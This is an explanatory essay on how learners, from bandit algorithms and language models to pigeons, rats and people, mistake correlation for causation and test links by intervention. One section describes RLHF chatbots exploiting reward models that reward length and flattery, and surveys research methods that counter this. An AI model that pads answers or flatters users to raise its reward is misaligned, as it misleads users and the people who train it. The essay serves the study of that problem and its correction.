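A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payouts. The learner ordinarily makes its own choices, so its experience is already a kind of experiment. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows that a hidden common cause can still mislead the learner.

In their example a casino has two machines. Gamblers are drunk half the time, and a machine's lights are blinking half the time. Together, these two facts determine which machine a gambler is drawn to. The casino knows this and sets the payouts accordingly:

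| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Anyone who watches the casino floor finds that both machines pay 15% of the time. State inspectors, who must enforce a legal minimum of 30%, send gamblers to machines at random and find that both pay exactly 30%. The inspectors have correctly measured P(win | do(machine)), but this is an average over the four situations, and in each situation one machine is much better than the other. A learner that keeps a single estimate per machine cannot detect these differences, and Bareinboim and colleagues found that standard bandit algorithms did no better than choosing at random.

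The gambler's own inclination supplies the missing information. A gambler who is about to play machine 1 must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on. These cases are equally likely, so following the inclination wins 15% of the time, while switching to machine 2 wins 45% of the time, the average of 50% and 40%. The figures are the same for a gambler about to play machine 2. Going against the inclination therefore wins three times as often as following it and 1.5 times as often as choosing at random.

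Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule. When the inclination is x, choose the action a with the highest value of

E(Yₐ | X = x)

This is the average payout that action a would have brought when the agent was about to take action x. If a and x are the same, the agent can estimate this average from ordinary observation. If they differ, the agent has to stop before acting, note what it was about to do and sometimes do something else.

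In a second casino, machine 1 wins more often when gamblers follow their inclination (40% against 15%), but machine 2 wins more often under random assignment (37.5% against 35%). Gamblers do better by playing the machine they aren't drawn to than by always playing the same one. Those drawn to machine 1 then win 60% of the time, and those drawn to machine 2 win 30%.

The researchers ran simulations of both casinos, each with 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible payouts for each option, draws one value from each range and plays the option with the highest draw. The table gives the average regret, which is the number of wins lost compared with a player who always knew the better machine:

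| Version of Thompson sampling | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats the inclination as part of the situation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses the casino-floor record and favours the leading option | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure follows from the payouts, since winning 30% of the time instead of 45% means 150 fewer wins in 1,000 plays. Most of the improvement comes from telling the learner what it was inclined to do. Once it has that information, the record from the casino floor, which is useless on its own, reduces the remaining exploration.

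The same idea helps the rooster that senses only darkness. Its body clock gives it an urge to crow in the hour before dawn, so the urge is evidence of the time. If it sometimes holds back when it feels the urge, it will find that the sun rises anyway.

The method requires the agent to have an inclination that varies with the hidden factor, and to observe it before acting. A doctor's first thought about a prescription may qualify. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) noted that nobody had yet validated the algorithm on realistic data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the rule from single choices to sequences of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that ordinary Thompson sampling doesn't catch up over time, because its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays.

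### Taking one's own actions for evidence

A program can learn to predict recorded behavior perfectly and still form a false link once it starts to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A program watches many rounds without being told where the prize was. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

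Now the program has to choose. It opens box 1 with probability one half, as the expert would, and then treats its choice as if the expert had made it. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the program infers that the prize is in box 1. It would have been equally sure of box 2 if it had opened that one. With θ for the prize's location, the faulty calculation and the right one are:

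P(prize | a) = Σ over θ of P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ over θ of P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

The adjustment formula applies here again, with the prize's location as the common cause of the expert's choice and the result. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion and distinguish it from the usual confounding in observational data. The program describes the expert correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from its own action.

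Bad results may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues built a test with five slot machines, of which the best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the program tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 isn't the best, so it should divide the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by three. But the program also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or six. Together, the two updates double the odds, which raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33% when it should have fallen to about 8%.

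Each kind of program ran three times, for 20 rounds each time. One of the programs that counted their own actions as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won 5 times, although machine 1 was the best. Another settled mostly on machine 2, and the third found machine 1. All three programs that treated their actions as interventions explored more at first and were mostly playing machine 1 by the end. Three short runs of each kind are enough to show the mechanism, but not to measure how often it occurs.

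Language models face the same problem because they learn to predict text that people wrote, then continue from their own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The chatbot's own words are actions, so unlike the customer's words, they aren't evidence about the menu. A program that treats both as evidence can mistake its guess for a fact. If it is then trained on its own output, the guess gains further apparent support.

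The effect can be negligible when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact, because they outweigh the false evidence. The error doesn't occur when nothing is hidden. Ordinary reinforcement learning also avoids it, because it treats the agent's actions as choices made from outside the model of the world. The danger arises when a program trained to predict someone else's behaviour has to act on less information than that person had. Ortega and colleagues extend the diagnosis to programs that act on a requested return, such as the Decision Transformer, since a return the user asks for isn't evidence about the situation either.

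Their remedy for an imitator requires an expert to be present during training. The program acts, the expert then reveals what he would have done, and the program adjusts the probability it gave the expert's action. The program's own action stays in its memory but doesn't count as evidence. Recordings alone don't allow this, because if the program chooses box 2 where the recorded expert chose box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. A different recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a round in which the prize was somewhere else. Even a data set with every possible sequence of events would have this problem, which Ortega and colleagues considered open in 2021.

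### Rewards for length and flattery

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The usual reward model assumes that

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If careful answers tend to be long, then care is a common cause of length and approval, and the reward model may give credit for length. The chatbot can then raise its score by padding.

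Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, distinguish this error from errors caused by too few comparisons. Extra data reduces those errors but not this one, and may even make it worse. An earlier study of three robot tasks, summarised in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), supports this distinction. It found that reward models learned from people's preferences picked up false causes even with large numbers of comparisons.

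To study flattery, Wang and colleagues made a data set in which the user suggests the correct answer but says he is unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." before the better response 80% of the time and before the worse response 20% of the time. A reward model that couldn't judge the answers would learn to give the phrase a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, because the formula converts a gap of that size into a probability of 0.8. A million more pairs made the same way would only bring the learned bonus closer to ln 4.

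Wang and colleagues base their correction on a condition they call counterfactual invariance, which requires an answer's score to stay the same if its length, or some other irrelevant feature, had been different and everything else about it unchanged. It is hard to change an answer's length without changing anything else, so the method enforces a weaker condition. It sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty during training when the distribution of scores differs between bins. They acknowledge that meeting this weaker condition is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. If good answers really are longer on average, the penalty also removes some true differences in quality from the scores. A second version of the penalty compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected ones with rejected ones, which should reduce this problem. They report that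 their method reduced bias from length and flattery, among other sources, in artificial and real data.

The causal diagram also has an arrow directly from the irrelevant feature to the human label, because the people who compare answers may like long ones. Length would then truly cause approval, and the reward model would represent its data accurately. The false link would be between approval and quality. Analyzing approval alone can't remove that link, so somebody has to decide that length shouldn't count.

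Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that this decision requires naming the feature in advance. A developer who penalises length may miss the next feature that the chatbot exploits. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one, which is meant to hold the true causes of preference. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the split is adjusted to make those predictions fail. A further training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original description, so that the reward model can't make the predictions fail by discarding information.

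Yang and colleagues tested this with language models of about seven billion parameters on mathematics and dialogue. They report more accurate reward models, better chatbots after training, and scores that depended less on length and flattery. It is less clear why the method should split the information correctly. Length helps to predict preferences in biased data, so training that drives predictive information out of the unused part could push information about length into the part that sets the score. A penalty on the amount of information in the scoring part works against this, but it doesn't distinguish a true cause from a feature that reliably occurs with it.

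Fokoué applies the adjustment formula directly. For each answer, the developer would average the score over the surface features, weighting them by how common they are overall. This again requires a list of the features. He also suggests randomly assigning templates that fix an answer's format independently of its content, which would turn part of the data collection into an experiment.

### Eight features too many

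Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight known false cues to CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The program earns a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Four numbers describe the physical state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The false cues revealed the best action during training but were random noise during testing. As with the brake light, the physical state during training determined both the cues and the best action, and the cues had no effect on the pole.

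They trained one program on all twelve features and another, which they call CausalPPO, on the four physical ones. Both used the same learning method, a common kind of policy gradient called PPO. The average returns were:

| Pole | Features used | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Standard | Physical 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | All 12 | 460 | 23 |
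| Twice as long | Physical 4 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | All 12 | 490 | 14 |
| Three times as heavy | Physical 4 | 346 | 347 |

The program with all twelve features lost at least 95% of its return in every test, and removing the extra features eliminated 99.8% to 100% of that loss. With the heavy pole, though, the program that relied on the extra features scored much higher in training, 490 against 346. A false cue can improve performance while the correlation lasts, so a developer who looked only at those training scores would have chosen the program that failed in testing.

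CausalPPO's designers created the eight false features and deleted them from its input, so the program didn't discover for itself which features to ignore. Twelve features can form 4,096 different subsets, and nothing in the training data favored the right one. De Haan and colleagues would look for it by trying subsets in the task, which would lead to some bad episodes. CausalPPO's designers didn't need these trials because they already knew that only the four physical quantities affect whether the pole falls.

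## What animals and people do with coincidence and prior knowledge

Unlike CausalPPO, animals and people have no designer to delete their false cues. But they have instincts and prior knowledge, which can matter more than how often two events coincide. A pigeon hatches with ways of looking for food, and a student knows that light things rarely move heavy ones.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, B. F. Skinner (1948) kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes each day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers counting them got the same totals. One bird turned counter-clockwise about the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into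 an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. The last made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

In Skinner's explanation, the bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does it more, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. The rooster that never tries silence keeps its habit in much the same way. Longer intervals between feedings leave more time for unrewarded repetitions, and Skinner found one minute much less effective than 15 seconds. But an established ritual could persist with less frequent feeding. One bird that was fed once a minute hopped from its right foot to its left, and after Skinner stopped the feedings, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when feeding resumed. When feeding resumed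 after a second period without food, the bird walked about the cage instead, as one would expect if chance determines the ritual.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four of their six pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Each bird settled into a fixed routine. Soon after eating, it did things such as turning in quarter circles, flapping its wings or pecking the floor. Later in the interval, it switched to another activity and continued it until the food came. Eventually this activity was almost always pecking at the wall around the food opening.

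On Skinner's account, coincidence should strengthen whatever the bird is doing when food arrives. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly had their heads in the food opening, and this behaviour coincided with food more often than any other. Yet pecking later replaced it abruptly. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in the earlier ones. Once a bird had started pecking before food, it kept doing so for the remaining 45 to 140 sessions. The circling and flapping fit Skinner's account no better, because they occurred when food was least likely, so food rarely came right after them.

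The birds' timing followed the food closely. The varying schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food for another eight. Two birds pecked slightly less in that gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning circles. When Staddon and Simmelhag made the food depend on pecking a key, the overall routine hardly changed.

They suggest that a pigeon pecks before food arrives because pecking is how it eats grain and it begins early, for roughly the same reason that Pavlov's dog salivated before food. They don't think this fully explains why one bird kept its head in the opening until after the schedule changed, or why the birds aimed their pecks at the wall. They also suspect that Skinner sometimes recorded the activities that follow eating, which can be more striking than the pecking, though his hopping bird was different because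 it hopped faster as feeding time approached.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found head bobbing and other behaviour directed at the wall, but pecking only in certain strains of pigeon or after long training. They argued that the behaviour was too similar from bird to bird to be accidental and too complex to be just an early start on eating. When they put the hopper in the middle of a large floor, the birds circled as if foraging on the ground. They concluded that the rituals probably develop from a pigeon's ordinary ways of looking for food.

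The most famous example of learning from coincidence is therefore weak. Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Skinner's short report doesn't give the number of sessions or how close in time each ritual came to the food, so readers can't check his explanation against his own birds. The later studies don't prove that coincidence never strengthens an action, and the bird that swapped hopping for walking may be a case where it did. But an observer who sees a hungry pigeon turning in circles shouldn't infer that it has learned to credit the circling with the food.

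### Blocking

What an animal learns from two signals that come together also depends on more than coincidence. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then added a light to the noise and continued the shocks. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, because the noise had blocked learning about it. Rats that had skipped the first stage did fear the light, although they had experienced it with the shock just as often.

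Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave the standard explanation in 1972. Each cue has a strength V, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the size of the outcome (1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't), ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets is a prediction error, like δ in temporal-difference learning but without the value of the next state. All the cues share this error, so if one cue already fully predicts the outcome, the error is zero and the other cues gain no strength.

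Let αβ be 0.2. After 20 trials with the noise alone, the noise has a strength of 0.988, and the remaining error is 0.012. Ten trials with noise and light together then raise the light's strength to only 0.006. In rats that start with both cues at zero, the same ten trials raise each cue's strength to about 0.5.

Blocking can protect a learner from a false link. If a rooster has already learned that a grey sky in the east predicts sunrise, it will give its own crow almost no credit. But blocking favours whichever cue was learned first, so a false link can also block a better one. If the rooster linked its crow to sunrise before it ever noticed the sky, it will give the sky almost no credit.

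### When the outcome would have come anyway

The setting in which an animal or person acts is also a cue, and it is present on every trial. Over many trials, the setting's associative strength comes to match the rate at which the outcome occurs without the action. The action's own strength approaches the contingency, the difference between the outcome's rate with the action and without it, which is zero for an action with no effect. Early in learning, the setting hasn't yet gained its full strength, so an action with no effect gets some of the credit.

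The table shows the average strength of an idle action when everything starts at zero and αβ is 0.1:

| How often the outcome occurs | How often the learner acts | Strength after 20 trials | Strength after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 0.15 |

A frequent outcome therefore produces a stronger false link, and frequent action makes the link stronger still and slower to fade.

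People make the same mistake. The psychologists Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and their colleagues have studied it by asking volunteers to judge a fictitious medicine. The fictitious patients recover equally often with or without it, typically about 80% of the time. Volunteers still tend to judge that the medicine works, more so when recovery is common and when they have given it to more patients. A volunteer who treats every patient never sees how often patients recover without the medicine.

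The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this illusion as a stage in learning that should pass. If an illusion persists no matter how many patients the volunteer sees, something else must sustain it, such as the volunteer giving too much weight to patients who were treated and recovered.

### What the rule leaves out

A barometer falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both. If it falls before every storm and at no other time, its associative strength under the Rescorla-Wagner rule approaches 1, just as it would if the barometer caused the storms. Waldmann, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Causal Learning in Rats and Humans* that associative theories like this one divide events into cues and outcomes, whether or not the cues are causes. A learner with only these strengths couldn't predict that pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

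They add that a causal model leaves less to remember. A learner who records how six events go together has 15 pairs to remember. If one of the six causes the other five, the learner can work out all 15 from five causal strengths, including pairs never observed together.

Patricia Cheng, a psychologist, proposed in 1997 that people use frequencies to estimate something they can't observe, which she called causal power. Let q be the probability that a candidate cause c, when present, produces the effect e. Let b be the probability that some other cause produces it. If the two work independently, and the other causes are just as common with c as without it, then

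P(e | c) = q + b − qb

P(e | no c) = b

The term qb prevents double counting of the occasions on which both causes would have produced the effect. Solving for q gives

q = (P(e | c) − P(e | no c)) / (1 − P(e | no c))

The numerator is the contingency. The denominator is the share of occasions on which the effect would not have happened anyway, so c had a chance to make a difference. Suppose hens come running in 90% of the hours with a crow and 80% of the hours without one. The contingency is only 0.1, but the crow could make a difference only in the 20% of hours when the hens would not have come anyway, so its power is 0.5. If the figures were 20% and 10%, the contingency would still be 0.1, but the power would be 0.11. Waldmann and colleagues cite experiments by Buehner and others in which people's estimates followed causal power, provided the question was unambiguous.

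For the rooster and the sunrise, the formula gives a different answer for each kind of record:

| Record | Sunrise with a crow | Sunrise without | Contingency | Formula for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crows by habit, all slots | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oversleeps twice, slot before dawn only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| Farmer picks the slot by lot | 1/24 | 1/24 | 0 | 0 |

The first answer is wrong because the crowing and the earth's rotation are not independent. The two lazy mornings avoid this fault, but they can't show that crowing is unable to make the sun rise, because the sun was about to rise anyway. Testing that requires crowing at midnight, which the farmer's lottery provides many times.

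The learner needs to know only that the other causes occur independently of the candidate cause, not what they are. Interventions are so useful because they help ensure this independence, but they aren't infallible. A patient who takes a pill also expects to get better, and the expectation, rather than the pill, may cause the improvement.

Waldmann and colleagues report that when people can see a rival cause, they tend to hold it constant, preferably by keeping it absent. The formula explains this preference. In the deaf farmer's yard, corn appeared on 90% of mornings with the lamp lit, so a crow could have made a difference on only one in ten of those mornings, compared with nine in ten when the lamp was dark.

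People don't always reason so well. Waldmann and colleagues think that people usually learn one link at a time and then chain the links together. This works when two events share a cause. A low barometer reading implies low pressure, and low pressure implies a storm, so the reading predicts a storm. But chaining fails when two causes share an effect. In Pearl's example, either rain or a broken bottle can make the grass wet, and chaining those links falsely connects the rain to the broken bottle, though the two need not be correlated.

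### Two candidates with the same record

Sometimes two possible causes always occur together, so a learner cannot compare what happens when only one is present. In an experiment by Merry Bullock with preschool children, a ball and a series of lights appeared to roll down parallel slopes towards a box, always at the same moment, and then a jack-in-the-box popped up. When the apparatus looked like a single box, the children credited the ball, which could plausibly have hit something. When a six-inch gap separated the jack from the slopes, older children were more likely to credit the lights, since electricity can cross a gap through hidden wires.

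The children brought this knowledge with them, so the experiment couldn't show where it came from. In *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, Lien and Cheng (2000) therefore taught people the background knowledge first. They asked 96 students to imagine applying for a job with a gardener who was testing plant foods that varied in colour and shape. One group saw figures in which foods with cool colours made most plants bloom and warm ones didn't. The other group saw the same foods, but the irregularly shaped ones worked.

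Both groups then learned that a friend in a distant country had used a new food, which was warm in colour and irregular in shape, and that four of his five plants had bloomed. The students weren't told how unfed plants did in the friend's garden, so they couldn't use the figures to separate the effect of the food from the effect of the garden. They rated whether most plants would bloom if the gardener used the same food at home, on a scale from −4 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly).

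Lien and Cheng also put the question to 70 other students who saw matching figures but had no lessons about colour or shape. The average ratings were:

| Earlier lesson | Students without the lesson | Students with it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shapes work, so the new food fits | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Cool colours work, so the new food doesn't fit | 1.50 | 0.11 |

All the students in the main experiment had noticed that the new food went with blooming. Knowledge that didn't fit removed nearly all the causal credit without changing what they had observed. The boost from knowledge that did fit was smaller, and it passed only a one-tailed test. (The right-hand figures come from two different test foods, one for each row.)

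These ratings leave out students who hadn't grasped the lesson, between 20% and 30% of each group. Excluding them could exaggerate the effect. But their ratings didn't differ reliably between the two groups, as one would expect if the lesson caused the difference among the other students.

The students also had to work out whether the lesson applied to single shades, to colours such as green, or to cool colours as a class. Lien and Cheng propose that people settle on the level with the greatest contingency. In the colour group, the contingency was 0.46 for single shades, 0.52 for named colours and 0.67 for warm against cool. Most students extended the lesson to a warm colour they had never seen. This was probably not just because warm colours look alike, since none of 20 other students who sorted the same items freely started by separating warm colours from cool ones or irregular shapes from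 regular ones.

Lien and Cheng explain the ratings by coherence: people try to explain as much as they can with as few causal rules as possible. They accept a new link if an existing rule covers it and reject it otherwise, and they should reject it more confidently if they know of another cause that explains the outcome. Lien and Cheng's example is the belief that ants move to higher ground before a storm. Few people conclude that the ants cause the storm, even if they have never seen ants migrate in fine weather. People know from pushing and lifting things that small forces don't move large masses, and a drop in air pressure accounts for the storm. The rooster's crow can be discounted as a cause of sunrise in the same way. A farmer who knows from experience that noise doesn't lift heavy objects, and who also knows that the earth turns, can explain the sunrise without the crow.

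A second experiment, with 56 students, tested the part about confidence. The friend fed his plants two new foods at once, one that fitted the earlier lesson and one that didn't. The students rated how strongly they would recommend each food to a customer who wanted blooms, again from −4 to 4. The foods that fitted averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, and those that didn't averaged between −0.5 and −2.4. Most of these negative ratings were much lower than the 0.11 in the first experiment, where no other food could have caused the result. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact. A person may also advise against buying a food simply because they doubt that it works.

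The same experiment included a case of blocking. The friend combined a food that both groups knew to work with a new one that was warm and irregular. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if each food counts as a single cue, the known food should block the new one in both groups. The colour group rejected the new food, giving it an average rating of −2.5, but blocking did not occur in the shape group, for whom the new food belonged to a class of foods that work. That group gave it 2.8, almost as high as the known food's 3.2.

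Background knowledge can't guarantee the right answer. The gardener's friend was fictional, and the story didn't establish whether his food worked. If his had been the first warm-coloured food to work, the students in the colour group would have discounted a real cause just as readily.

### Rats and the tone they made themselves

It is harder to establish whether animals also distinguish causes from signals. Aaron Blaisdell, Michael Waldmann and two colleagues tested this with rats in 2006. The rats learned in separate stages that a light came before a tone and that the same light came before food. A rat that represents the light as a common cause of both should expect food when it hears the tone, because the light has probably been on. If the rat has just produced the tone itself, however, the tone is no evidence about the light.

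Waldmann and colleagues calculate the difference exactly. Suppose the light is on 10% of the time and is the only thing in the cage that produces the tone. Hearing the tone then raises the probability that the light is on to 100%. Now add a lever that always produces the tone. After a press, the lever fully accounts for the tone, so the probability that the light is on stays at 10%. The rat can reach this result just by treating its own press as another cause of the tone, without performing Pearl's surgery on its equations.

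In the test, some rats had a lever that sounded the tone, and others heard the tone without having caused it. The rats that had caused it looked for food less often, as measured by nose pokes into the feeding place. Causing the sound made no such difference for another sound that had come directly before food in training. The difference also disappeared when the training used a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. That fits the causal account, since the tone in such a chain should lead to food whatever caused it.

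Dominic Dwyer and colleagues replied in 2009 with an associative explanation, that a rat pressing a lever has less time to poke its nose into the feeder. In their own experiments, they also didn't find the selective pattern that the causal account requires. The sound that came directly before food counts against their explanation, because pressing should have interfered with nose-poking there too. But this objection holds only if the selective pattern is reliable, which is in dispute.

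The disagreement about people is narrower. Le Pelley, Griffiths and Beesley, in *Associative accounts of causal cognition*, accept that people are sensitive to causal structure and can describe mechanisms and make predictions from them. An associative theory could still explain much of the learning behind these abilities. For example, it could account for the gardener's students by giving "irregular" and "warm" their own associative strengths, which would then apply to any new food with those features. But it would have to explain how the students came to use features that hardly anyone picked out when sorting the items freely. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) instead start from the claim that an agent needs causal representations to act successfully, and ask which parts of human causal thinking other species share. The rat experiments bear directly on that question, but they can't answer it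 while their result is in dispute.

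## Testing a suspected link by acting and by holding back

A rooster that suspects its crow of raising the sun can run two tests. It can crow at one in the morning and see whether the sun comes up, or stay silent at dawn and see whether the sun comes up anyway. Crowing early tests whether the action is sufficient for the outcome, and staying silent tests whether it is necessary.

If the rooster crows at one o'clock and the sun stays down, crowing isn't enough to raise the sun at that hour. Crowing could still be one of several things a sunrise requires, just as a match needs oxygen as well as striking. If the sun rises without a crow, as it did on the two mornings when the rooster overslept, sunrise doesn't need the crow, though crowing might still be able to raise the sun.

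A real link can fail both tests. Suppose the hens come running when it is light and at least one of two roosters crows. If the first rooster crows at one in the morning, no hens come, because it is dark. The hens still come when he is silent at dawn, because the second rooster crows. Someone would have to silence the second rooster and compare what the hens do in daylight when the first one crows and when he doesn't.

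People find it harder to learn that an effect needs several causes together. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects and a machine that certain objects switched on. On some machines any one of these objects was enough, and on others all of them had to be present. If a single object switches the machine on, the learner knows at once that it is enough alone. If two objects together switch it on, either might have been enough alone, so the learner has to take each away in turn.

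On the machines that needed a combination, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the people who watched those same tests and results. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the evidence can't explain the difference. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. They may have mistaken those results for the results of the tests they had proposed.

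### What a coin flip removes

In the deaf farmer's yard, the lamp was lit on most crowing mornings and few silent ones. If the rooster flips a coin each morning to decide whether to crow, the lamp will be lit on about half of the crowing mornings and half of the silent ones, and the false difference of 0.48 in the chance of corn will disappear.

The coin replaces all the usual causes of the crow, so unlike the adjustment formula, it also removes the influence of common causes that nobody has recorded.

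One group can still have more lit mornings than the other by chance. With 100 mornings in each group, the shares of lit mornings would typically differ by about 7 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.7.

One coin can't separate the crow from the flap that always goes with it. That takes a second coin for the flap.

### Why exploration is a weaker test

Most reward-learning programs already choose some actions at random, but they usually do so one step at a time, and a habit can last many steps.

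*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent's own habit can create a false link. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It learns one path for each colour and can then forget the signal, because its position shows which path it is on. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze that pushed the agent from one path to the other, the agent could no longer choose the right goal. Its position had predicted the right goal only because it always took the same path for each colour.

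If the agent moved completely at random, its position wouldn't reveal the signal, so it would have to remember the signal. Occasional random moves weaken the link between position and signal much less. Suppose the agent moves at random on one step in ten, choosing among four directions, and that changing paths takes two moves down in a row. The chance that two given steps are both random moves down is 1 in 1,600. The agent's habitual moves, by contrast, produce thousands of examples in which position and signal agree.

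*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, it goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy as well. Suau found in three simple tasks that subtracting a baseline helped agents cope with such detours. The baseline gives rare situations more weight relative to common ones, but no weighting can help with a situation that never occurs.

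### How many mornings a test takes

One silent dawn followed by a sunrise settles whether the sun needs the crow. Most outcomes are less reliable, and then the learner has to compare rates. Let p₁ be the success rate with the action and p₂ the rate without it. By the normal approximation, the number of trials needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

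The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that an action with no effect would pass the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, n is 385. A rooster that can run one trial a day would need these times:

| Success with the action | Success without it | Trials in each condition | Time at one trial a day |
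|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 91 | 6 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 385 | 2.1 years |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 1,562 | 8.6 years |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 39,237 | 215 years |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the work, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

If the rooster loses more by staying silent than by crowing, it can limit its silence to one morning in ten. To tell 0.6 from 0.5, it then needs 218 silent mornings instead of 385, but the whole experiment grows from 770 mornings to 2,180.

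Extra candidates require more trials because each needs its own comparison and each is another chance for a false positive. If the rooster tests ten useless actions at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work. A simple correction is to test each at the 0.5% level, which raises the requirement from 385 to 653 trials per condition. Ten separate experiments would then take 13,060 mornings. If the rooster instead flips ten coins every morning, one for each action, every morning counts towards all ten comparisons and about 1,306 mornings are enough.

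That saving applies to the average effect of each action, but not to testing every combination of actions. Ten actions have 1,024 combinations. Even the number of pairs grows quickly, and Cooper and Velasquez (2026) point out in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that a hundred chemical compounds form 4,950 pairs, so a learner with many candidates has to choose which experiments are worth running.

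### Rewarding an agent for finding its own errors

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) turns that choice into a reward-learning problem. It also begins with a rooster. An observer who can't control the rooster can still discover that its crowing doesn't cause the sunrise, by moving out of earshot and seeing the sun rise anyway.

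A calculation in the paper explains why random wandering seldom leads to such a discovery. In terms of the rooster, suppose a model can predict sunrise from the crow, which is never wrong near the farm, or from a grey sky, which the observer overlooks one time in ten. To reach a place without roosters, the observer has to choose the correct one of two directions ten times in a row. A random walker ends up there in about one episode in a thousand. If q is the share of episodes that end there and p is the share in which the observer overlooks the sky, the best linear model gives the sky a weight of

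q / (p + q − pq)

With q at 0.001 and p at 0.1, that is 0.01, so the model relies almost entirely on the crow. More wandering doesn't help, because q stays the same. If the observer deliberately goes there half the time, the weight rises to 0.91. (If the sky were a perfect clue, a single visit would be enough, because only the sky would fit all the data.)

The agent that Volodin and colleagues built first acts at random and records features of its world. A linear model learns to predict each feature from all the features one step earlier, and a penalty pushes weak weights towards zero. The weights that remain large count as causal links. The researchers then use the model to set a new reward, train the agent on that reward, add the resulting data to the old and fit the model again. They want the model G* whose worst case is least bad:

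G* = arg min over G of max over π of L(G, π)

Here L is the model's squared prediction error on data from policy π. By this standard, a link is spurious if some way of behaving would make it predict badly. They tried three rewards:

- The loss reward pays the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.
- The edge reward picks one link and pays for a high value of the supposed cause together with a low value of the supposed effect.
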